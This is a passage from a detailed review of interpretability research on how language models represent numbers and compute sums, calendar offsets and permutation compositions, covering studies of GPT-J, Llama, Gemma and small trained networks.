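| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

A candidate that is wrong by 1 scores far below the right answer, while one that is wrong by 10 scores only 0.19 below it. A candidate that is wrong by 100 gets the same score as the right answer, so the model needs something else, such as the plain term a, to tell 14 from 114. GPT-J doesn't weight the circles equally, but its logits do rise and fall most strongly with a period of 10. They also tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers that are 10 too low are more common than answers that are 10 too high.

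Adding along a line would be less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors very closely (R² = 0.997). But when they used positions on that line to add, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer. Short circles solve this by placing neighbours far apart, much as extra frequencies do in the modulus-113 network.

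### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method, in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might be active when the result is between 200 and 290, another when the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5, and another when the two inputs are equal. Together, these neurons raise the probability of the correct answer, though none is enough to determine it alone.

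Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found two parallel pathways for addition. One estimates the sum and the other works out its last digit. For 47 + 36, an estimate of about 80 and a last digit of 3 would give 83. Numbers ending in 3 are ten apart, so the estimate can be wrong by as much as 4 without changing the answer. A larger error would make the answer wrong by exactly 10, which is GPT-J's typical mistake.

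Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, proposed a tidier scheme, in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. ("Modular" here means built from separate parts, not involving remainders.) They looked for neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one column, then copied those activations from one sum to another. If the proposal is right, a model working on 347 + 231 = 578 that receives the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 should answer 573.

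In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as intended in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the answer did change, it was mostly in the right column, so the neurons are fairly specific. But many swaps left the answer unchanged, and the groups contained, on average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer examined in Llama 3 8B. A group that large probably includes many neurons that respond to a digit without helping to compute the result.

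Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that a heuristic that looks separate may be part of the calculation for one column. They found a neuron that detects even results in the units group, and one that detects results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They present this idea as preliminary because they inspected only the highest-ranked neurons and did so by eye.

### Carrying

The two accounts differ on whether a model has to carry. If it adds column by column, 47 + 36 gives 7 tens and 13 units, and it needs another step to turn the 7 into an 8. If it adds angles on a circle of period 100, the angles for 47 and 36 add up to the angle for 83 without a carrying step.

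Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J fails to carry. If it did, sums that need a carry should be more common among the answers that are 10 too low than among its other mistakes, but they weren't. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from a sum with a carry, 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer shifted mainly towards 572 and much less towards 582, so those neurons control the last digit but don't pass on the carry. The researchers concluded that the model probably handles carries separately.

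Neither result rules out the other account. A model that adds on circles could behave just as Llama did, because replacing the last digit on the short circles would leave the period-100 circle unchanged. The tests also used different models. Running both tests on one model, with sums that need carries, would help settle the question.

### Symbols, words and code

Most of these experiments used bare sums such as "47 + 36 =". Language models also process arithmetic in sentences and programs, and the format can greatly affect their accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, solved 21% of a set of multiplications written in symbols but 73% of the same set written in Python.

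Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether such gaps arise because the model uses different neurons for each format. In three Llama models, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, separately for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Removing the shared neurons greatly reduced performance in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had very little effect.

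Next, they took problems that Llama 3 8B solved when they were written in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. But the successful run had already solved the same problem, so the copied activations may have contained the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model writes its results in the same neurons whatever the format, but weaker evidence about whether it computes them in the same way. The neurons' apparent roles also varied with the format. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fitted the same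 types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% of the shared neurons for the other operations.

A coarser comparison supports the same conclusion. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) mapped the important connections between attention heads and MLPs in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The circuits in these models depended more on the operation than on the vocabulary. Those for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the models used a different circuit when they only had to spell out the same expression without calculating it.

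Language models may still need additional components to read a problem. Naganna and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a small set of attention heads can bring the numbers together in simple prompts but not in word problems or code. They study only what happens afterwards, in the MLPs at the last position.

### Six months after August

Calendar questions are the clearest test of transfer because they require modular addition. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle at the position of the month's name in the prompt. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Someone who knew how the modulus-113 network works would have expected Llama to turn the circle halfway around instead.

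Llama's mistakes suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle. A circle has no beginning, so counting four months from November should be no harder than counting four months from January. With intervals of up to 24 months, Llama answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count ran past December. It also did poorly on explicit questions about remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24.

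Feucht and colleagues first looked for the point where the model combines the month with the interval. They used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that finds a few directions in the activations that represent one variable in a calculation. If the search has found the directions for the starting month, copying the values along them from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

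Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps at the last position in the prompt worked in 93% of cases for the month and 97.5% for the interval. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. The model had evidently combined the month and the interval there. The same layer also did the addition for weekdays, hours and plain sums. But the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

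They then copied activations between different tasks. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. This worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable month questions when nothing is copied in. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time.

In the reverse experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, and the model answered 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the expected number over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, which a calculation modulo 12 would not do, since both correspond to March.

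The same method shows where the model goes wrong. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". The researchers copied its activations from the questions it got wrong into plain addition problems, and in 63% of cases the model then gave the correct total (30 in this example). In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Representing the sum on circles would also explain the answers that were too high by 100. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama's activations for plain sums. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the totals are always small.

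To test whether the circles affect the model's answers, researchers located the circles using only plain sums, then moved the activations for month questions to new positions on them. On average, the model answered with the month for the new number. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method mostly failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The circles clearly influence the answer, but the later layers may also use other information.

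### Twenty-eight neurons

Much of the addition in layer 18 depends on only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. Feucht and colleagues tested them by setting either these neurons or all the others in the MLP to zero. The calendar questions here cover intervals of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Accuracy of the intact model | With only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
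| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% |

The neurons form groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22. The period-10 neurons together point to 2 on their circle, the period-5 neurons also point to 2, and the period-2 neurons point to "even". Two neurons distinguish odd from even. When the researchers removed just those two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. Similarly, in the table of scores above, removing period 2 would cut the right answer's lead over a candidate that is off by 1 from 2.88 to 0.88.

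Llama's neurons have an advantage over those in the small networks because each one multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of the sums through a non-linear step. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour, a, and the other mainly on the interval, b, so their product is the kind that the trigonometric identities require. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model uses this multiplication to combine the two inputs, but they don't show that it follows the identities exactly.

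The account also covers only one model and doesn't explain how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where most of the mistakes arise. The 28 neurons probably leave out some with long periods, since removing the rest of the layer reduced accuracy mostly on sums of large numbers. It is unclear how the model numbers the weekdays. The copying experiments worked best if Monday counted as 5, while moving the activations around the circles worked best if Saturday counted as 0. These may be the same numbering, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, which has the same position as 0 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

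### Why the circle of months was misleading

The circle of months appears when the model reads a month's name and again when it is about to produce one. In between, the model calculates with numbers. The circle may help it identify August as the eighth month, or choose between February and March at the end, but the model doesn't add by moving around it.

The modulus-113 network uses the same circles to represent numbers and to add them, because addition is its only task. A language model has to represent many facts about August, such as which months come before and after it and what the weather is like. It also has to add numbers in all kinds of text. Once it has learned to add in base 10, it can answer calendar questions by converting the inputs to numbers and converting the sum back to a day, month or hour, so it doesn't need separate methods for addition modulo 7, 12 and 24.

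Here, the small networks suggested a reasonable hypothesis, and a first look at the activations seemed to confirm it, but interventions showed that it was wrong. Reading the activations had the same weakness in small networks, but researchers could assume that a strong pattern had something to do with the task because each network had only one.

### Which parts of the small-network finding recur

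Like the small networks, language models represent numbers with periodic features and use several circles in parallel. Short periods separate neighbouring numbers and long periods separate distant ones, as the different frequencies do in the small networks. The choice of circles is more predictable in language models. Small networks trained from different random seeds learn different frequencies, while periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in language models from different developers.

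The small networks use a single algorithm in the task's own modulus, and this part of their method doesn't recur in language models. The work on small networks gave researchers no reason to expect periods of 5 and 10 in a question about months, where the modulus is 12. Predicting those periods requires knowing what else the model has learned.

Much of the apparent conflict between circles and heuristics comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to every fifth total is a heuristic when considered alone, but it helps to mark a position on a circle when combined with the other period-5 neurons. The rectangles in the Pizza networks work together in a similar way. Neurons that respond to a range, such as 200 to 290, are harder to fit, though they could be using a circle with a long period or the plain term a.

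Language models also differ from one another. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model that also reads images. In each model, the researchers found the directions that control the answer to a sum and picked the 11 that best matched the circles. Changing only these 11 produced 84% of the full effect in Llama and 23% in Gemma. Changing only the remaining 11 in Gemma produced 7%, so most of the effect appeared only when both sets were changed together. Moving the activations to a new position on the circles produced the intended number 52% of the time in Llama but about 5% of the time in Gemma, which is no better than chance.

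Gemma's activations nevertheless show a clear circle of period 10, so someone who looked only for circles would have concluded that both models add in the same way.

One possible reason for the difference is that Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, while Llama produces a number such as 83 as a single token. Gemma therefore has to output the 8 first and keep the 3 for later. Juan and colleagues found directions in Gemma's activations that hold this later digit. When two answers began with the same digit, swapping the activations along these directions kept the first digit and changed the second to match the other answer in 78% of cases.

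Results from Gemma also complicate the idea of one shared representation for all formats. Juan and colleagues showed it sums as pictures and made changes along the directions that controlled its answers to the same kind of sum in text. These changes had only 53% of the effect of changes along directions found for pictures. Rotating and rescaling them to fit raised the figure to 91%. The model arranges the numbers in nearly the same pattern for text and pictures but stores the pattern along different directions. An explanation that lists particular directions or neurons in one setting may therefore need refitting in another, even in the same model.

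## Why do number representations in language models form circles?

If a model such as Gemma 4 12B can have a clear circle without obviously relying on it, the circle may have come from something other than arithmetic. In a network that adds modulo 113, only the task can produce a circle, because the inputs are arbitrary labels and every number appears equally often in the table of sums. In text, however, some numbers appear far more often than others, and in different contexts, and a model can learn a wave-like pattern from these differences alone.

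### Spikes at 2, 5 and 10

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in many kinds of system. They took the embedding vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in order and used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of the wave at each period. A spike at period 10 means the vectors have a strong component that repeats every ten numbers.

Every system the researchers examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and recurrent models such as Mamba, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. They also included GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. The spikes appeared even when the researchers used no model and just counted how often each number occurs in the training text.

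The counts are periodic because people like round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) reports 14,819 uses of 100, compared with 881 of 99 and 429 of 101, in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. A graph that jumps at every tenth number has period 10, and a Fourier transform splits it into waves that fit a whole number of times into ten steps. These include waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, so the preference for round numbers could produce all three spikes by itself.

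To see whether the spikes reflect anything useful, Fu and colleagues trained their own models, most with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then fitted linear probes to predict, from the embedding of a number n, the remainder when n is divided by T. A linear probe is a classifier that computes one weighted sum of a vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

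The transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent model, scored 95 and 78. The LSTM, a recurrent model from the 1990s, scored at chance, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The raw counts also scored at chance.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary for a probe to work but not sufficient. Suppose we sort N numbers into T classes by their remainder and average the vectors in each class. Then

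Φ_T / N = (1/T) · Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖²

Here Φ_T is the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers, μ_r is the average vector for remainder r, and μ is the average of all the vectors. The right-hand side measures how far apart the class averages μ_r are. If Φ_T is zero, the averages coincide, and a linear probe fitted in the usual way can't separate the classes. But the formula doesn't measure how widely the vectors in each class scatter around their average.

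The proof uses a deliberately simple embedding that places each number on a line. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m is the number of whole T's in n, and let

e(n) = A·r + B·m

If T = 10, A = 5 and B = 0.03, then 47 is at 35.12, and all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38. Numbers ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate the last digits perfectly.

If B = 31, then 47 is at 159, between 50 at 155 and 51 at 160, and the last digits are now mixed together along the whole line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each answer, and nearly every stretch contains all ten digits in equal amounts. The probe can therefore be at most about 11% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. But the class averages are still exactly 5 apart, so the strength at period 10 is unchanged.

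The theorem is about strength at a period, but a spike must also stand out from neighbouring periods. With B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line, which has the same strength at period 10 but no spike. With B = 31, the spike is still clearly visible, so the example supports the point.

Similarly, the LSTM's class averages are far apart, but the numbers within each class vary so much in the same directions that the classes overlap. On a standard measure of class separability, the LSTM is about a hundred times worse than the transformer. Its spectrum also looks much like that of the raw counts, which suggests that its number embeddings capture little beyond how common each number is.

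Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including one by Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra. The warning is good, but the modulus-113 network is a poor example of the problem because the evidence for the Clock also included interventions.

### What makes the last digit readable

The researchers next damaged the training data while keeping the transformer and training method the same. In some runs, they limited how many numbers or tokens the model could see together. In others, they replaced the numbers.

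| Training data | Probe score for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | Chance |

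The random draws kept only each number's overall frequency. The spikes were nearly identical in every run, including this one, so number frequencies are enough to produce them, but not enough to make the last digit readable. Some of the additional information comes from the words around a number, because the model scored 45.0 even when it never saw two numbers together. More comes from other numbers nearby. The experiments don't identify which phrases matter, though prices ending in 99 are an obvious candidate.

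Architecture matters too. The LSTM failed, but two other recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did well. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, also affected the scores. The transformer scored 85.4 with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW. The spectra looked the same in each case.

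### Learning from sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. The result depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Theirs splits long numbers into chunks of three digits, so a model working on 123,847 + 456,391 has to produce 580 and 238 as separate tokens. The last chunk comes from 847 + 391 = 1,238 with the thousand carried over, so the model has to add modulo 1,000. The first chunk is also a sum modulo 1,000, plus the carry.

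On sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the models reached nearly perfect probe scores for periods T = 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. This result is the closest match to the small networks, because the task contains modular addition and the periods divide the modulus.

The results differ for sums such as 412 + 359 = 771, because each number is a single token and the total never passes 999. The data therefore fit addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 equally well. The spikes varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. One of the networks still learned to add pairs it had not seen in training, so a network can learn addition without making the last digit readable in its embeddings.

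Changing only the tokenizer on six-digit sums had the same effect. The model learned readable remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into chunks, but not when most numbers were single tokens. Splitting may not be the only cause of the difference, because single tokens for six-digit numbers require a vocabulary of up to a million numbers, and each one appears less often.

The periods depend on the number system. Models trained on base-15 sums learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 that probes could read, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 found in base 10. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. The researchers suggest that this is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, which lets a model solve two smaller problems, as in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The number 16 is a power of 2, so it can't be split this way. This explanation fits the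 results, but they cover only three bases.

### Circles of months and chords

The months form a circle for a different reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived it from how often pairs of words appear near each other. This is the only information that methods such as word2vec, an early way of learning word vectors, use. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is roughly

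log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. It is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that the learned vectors are made from the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of these values.

If the table's value for two months depends only on how far apart they are, January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are cosines and sines. If the values also fall off exponentially with distance, the wave that completes n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)), where σ is larger when the values fall off more slowly. The yearly wave is therefore the strongest, and its cosine and sine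 place the twelve months on a circle, although the derivation doesn't involve adding months.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found both circles and open curves in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of articles discuss.

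Setting every month-to-month co-occurrence value to what chance would predict also left the circle of months intact. Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than others, and these differences were enough to recover the order of the months.

The proof covers only word vectors. The match with language models is an observation, although a fairly convincing one. The theory also doesn't directly explain the number circles, because numbers, like years, don't wrap around. A circle of period 10 would need something extra, such as numbers with the same last digit appearing in similar contexts. The experiments with damaged text suggest that they do.

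Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument from circles to other groups. If none of a group's rearrangements of the words changes the co-occurrence values, the word vectors consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, using a group that shifts chords up or down and exchanges major with minor. The order of these operations matters, as it does for permutations. The symmetry captured 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence values, and the predicted chord positions matched the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

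This matters because Chughtai and colleagues found irreducible representations in networks they had trained to compose group elements, a task that Bach's chorales do not involve. Finding an irreducible representation in a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the model composes group elements.

### How much a circle tells us

Circles can have different causes in the two kinds of network. In a modular-addition network, the circle exists because it helps to compute the answer. In a language model, text statistics could produce a circle whether or not the model adds by moving around it, so a researcher who finds one learns little about how the model adds. This would explain why Llama has a circle of months that it doesn't use for the addition itself.

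Plotting methods can also produce misleading curves. Researchers often find circles with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which data vary most. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn neuroscientists that this method produces waves from almost any data that change smoothly over time or space. Plotting two such waves against each other can give a neat curve even if nothing in the system oscillates.

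None of this undermines the evidence from interventions on GPT-J and Llama, since the spectra were only a reason to try those experiments.

Another good defence of the resemblance is that real language models nearly always end up with more than spikes. Fu and colleagues probed eight existing models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights, and all of them scored at least 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, also scored 84 for T = 7 and 92 for T = 9, where most of the others were near chance. So the failures in the controlled experiments may be rare in practice. The transformer trained on the original text also learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random draws. But readable remainders may not be the reason, because random draws remove almost everything a model could learn about numbers from context.

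In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families share the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The experiment shows that later layers can use numbers in this form, which a probe can't establish. It doesn't show that tidier waves improve a model's own arithmetic, because the researchers supplied the answer.

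The main exception is OLMo 2 32B. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found no clear wave pattern in its number embeddings, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than most of the models with clear waves. The paper examined only the model's embedding table, so circles may still form in later layers. The later study by Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion weights because of hardware limits, so it did not test OLMo 2 32B.

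## Do language models combine permutations the way small networks do?

When researchers trained language models to combine long sequences of permutations, the models combined neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on. The small networks that compose permutations don't need to do this, because they only combine two. In ordinary text, language models seem not to use this kind of composition when they can do without it.

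### Following objects from box to box

Suppose three boxes hold objects A, B and C, and someone repeatedly swaps the contents of any two boxes. Each swap is a permutation, so the arrangement after ten swaps comes from composing all ten in order. Following a changing situation like this is called state tracking. A model has to do something similar to follow a chess game or work out a variable's value partway through a program.

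*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies permutations because of a mathematical result from 1986. The result shows that any task in a large family, which includes evaluating logical formulas and simulating any machine with a finite number of states, can be converted into tracking the order of five or more objects. Tracking that order is therefore as hard as any task in the family.

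A sequence of permutations is much harder to handle than a pair. A researcher can list all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects, but not all of the about 6 × 10²⁰ sequences of ten, and changing any one permutation in a sequence changes the answer. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another before it answers.

For example, let X mean "swap the contents of the first two boxes" and Y mean "swap the contents of the last two". Starting from ABC, the moves X, Y, X, Y, Y, Y, Y, X give BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, CBA, CAB, CBA and finally BCA. This takes eight steps, and each one depends on the result of the one before.

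The alternative is to combine neighbouring moves before applying them to the objects. X followed by Y shifts every object one box to the left, with the first object moving to the end. Y followed by X shifts everything to the right, and Y followed by Y changes nothing.

| Round | Moves still to be combined |
|---|---|
| Start | X, Y, X, Y, Y, Y, Y, X |
| 1 | left, left, no change, right |
| 2 | right, right |
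| 3 | left |

(With three boxes, two shifts to the left equal one to the right.) A single shift to the left turns ABC into BCA, as before, but this method took three rounds instead of eight steps. Each round halves the list, so n moves take about log₂(n) rounds, or seven for 100 moves. The method works because composition is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same.

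The combinations within a round don't depend on one another, so a transformer can do them all in the same layer. Twelve layers could then handle 4,096 moves at one round per layer, compared with only twelve at one move per layer.

### Two mechanisms in trained language models

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and trained models to output the arrangement after each permutation. Most were Pythia models with 160 million weights, already trained to predict text. The researchers also tested other sizes, GPT-2 models, and models that started from random weights.

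They compared the models with four possible procedures:

| Procedure | What the model has worked out after l layers |
|---|---|
| Step by step | The arrangement after about l moves |
| Fully parallel | Every arrangement, once l reaches a fixed number |
| Associative | The arrangement after about 2^l moves |
| Parity-associative | The parity of every arrangement after a few layers, and the full arrangement after about 2^l moves |

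A permutation's parity is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Parity is easy to compute for a long sequence of permutations, because a model only has to check whether the number of odd ones is odd, and their order doesn't matter. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements.

Li and colleagues used linear probes to see which arrangements they could read from each layer. They also changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the model's answer, and then restored the original activations for the first few positions at one layer. If the original answer didn't come back, the model had already moved the information it needed to later positions. Under the associative procedure, the stretch of early positions that no longer matters should roughly double in length with each layer.

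Every type of evidence split the models into the same two groups, associative and parity-associative. No model showed signs of the step-by-step procedure or the fully parallel one, although in theory the parallel one needs only a fixed number of layers to combine permutations of three objects.

In the parity-associative models, some attention heads in the early layers concentrated on the odd permutations. One head in a three-object model gave them significantly more attention than the even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the comparable associative model did so at more than about 3%. By roughly the second layer, a probe gave the right arrangement a probability of one third, as expected from parity alone, since three of the six arrangements have each parity. In the later layers, the representations of the six arrangements formed a triangular prism. One direction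 encoded the parity, and the position within the triangle encoded the rest. The arrangements that shared a corner of the triangle varied between runs.

Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a procedure, and expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated. For instance, attention in the associative models formed a tree, but the tree had redundant and crossing branches.

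### What decides which mechanism a model learns

Model size had little effect on whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative mechanism. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they hadn't. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed which mechanism a model learned.

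The researchers could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative mechanism, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, in which some permutations tended to occur together, always learned the associative mechanism, but training on random documents had no such effect.

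Which method a model learns affects how reliably it handles long sequences. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Of the models trained on sequences of 25 moves, only the associative ones could handle 50. The parity-associative models still got parity right at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the non-parity part of the calculation is brittle and may rely partly on memorisation.

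The split between two mechanisms resembles the weak form of universality that Chughtai and colleagues found in small networks.

### Why depth helps

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of networks that read k elements of a group and output their product. It shows that networks with a single hidden layer learn one irreducible representation at a time under an idealised form of training that starts from weights near zero. The loss stays level, drops as the network learns a representation, and then levels off again.

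The theory also predicts that networks learn the highest-scoring representations first. If the inputs are bare labels, a representation by real d × d matrices scores 1/d^((k−1)/2), where k is the number of permutations being combined. For permutations of five objects, the sign representation (d = 1) scores twice as high as a 4 × 4 representation when k = 2, but 512 times as high when k = 10. The small difference at k = 2 may explain why Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks combined only two permutations, saw no consistent order. It doesn't explain why their networks preferred one of the two 4 × 4 representations, because both get the same score.

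A single hidden layer is a very inefficient way to combine a long sequence. It has to multiply all k inputs together, but each neuron in the theory can only add its inputs and apply a power to the sum. For two inputs, the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

solves the problem. With more inputs, the same trick needs a neuron for every combination of plus and minus signs, and each additional input doubles the number of combinations. For addition modulo 113, the construction takes 336 neurons to add two numbers and 315,392 to add ten.

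Deeper networks avoid this growth because they can combine two elements at a time. Marchetti and colleagues constructed a recurrent network that multiplies the elements one after another in k steps, and a multilayer network that combines them in pairs in log₂(k) layers. The multilayer network follows the same plan as Li and colleagues' associative models. In both constructions, each irreducible representation has its own part of the calculation.

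The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. According to *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), if a model is trained only on final answers, a broad class of practical training methods needs exponentially more examples as the number of compositions grows. Training becomes feasible if the model starts with short compositions that double in length at each stage. Li and colleagues' models had similar help, since they received the correct arrangement after every move, including the first few.

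### The schedule and the single step

Wu and colleagues studied single pairs of permutations and described how individual neurons combine them by comparing the corners of a geometric shape. Li and colleagues studied sequences and found the order in which a model combines its inputs, but did not work out how a layer performs one combination. A complete explanation of state tracking would need to cover both the order of the combinations and how a layer performs each one.

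The schedule depends on the architecture. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The models had to track the state of a machine whose next state depends on its current state and the next input symbol. The state after k symbols became correct on the kth pass, the step-by-step schedule that Li and colleagues had not found in ordinary transformers. When the researchers copied the activations for the eighth symbol from one run into another, the next 24 states and outputs followed the copied state exactly in all 237 test cases in each of ten models. But training encouraged this schedule by including shorter sequences and giving each one as many passes as it had symbols.

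Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, came closer to connecting the two levels. They trained recurrent networks on the 60 even permutations of five objects. Partway through training, the networks tracked the positions of two objects but not the other three. That left three possible arrangements, so the networks were right about one third of the time. The three arrangements that share the same positions for the two tracked objects form a coset, and there are 20 such cosets. In four of the six networks, the average activations for the 20 cosets lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each new permutation rotated one corner to another. When they copied the activations from one run to another along only the few directions that held this shape, at least 90% of the next 50 predictions followed the copied coset.

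The dodecahedron closely resembles the shapes that Wu and colleagues found in networks that combine a single pair of permutations. But Zhang and Li saw no such stage in the standard transformers they surveyed. Those models often tracked the first few moves exactly, then kept only information that doesn't depend on the order of the moves. For four objects, this information is the parity, which leaves 12 possibilities. The models were correct about one time in 12. In one case, five million training updates extended exact tracking to only nine moves. Li and colleagues' models, which were larger, did far better.

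### Boxes described in sentences

Li and colleagues studied only models trained on permutations, so their results show what such models can learn. The paper leaves open whether language models use these mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary language, such as the events of a story.

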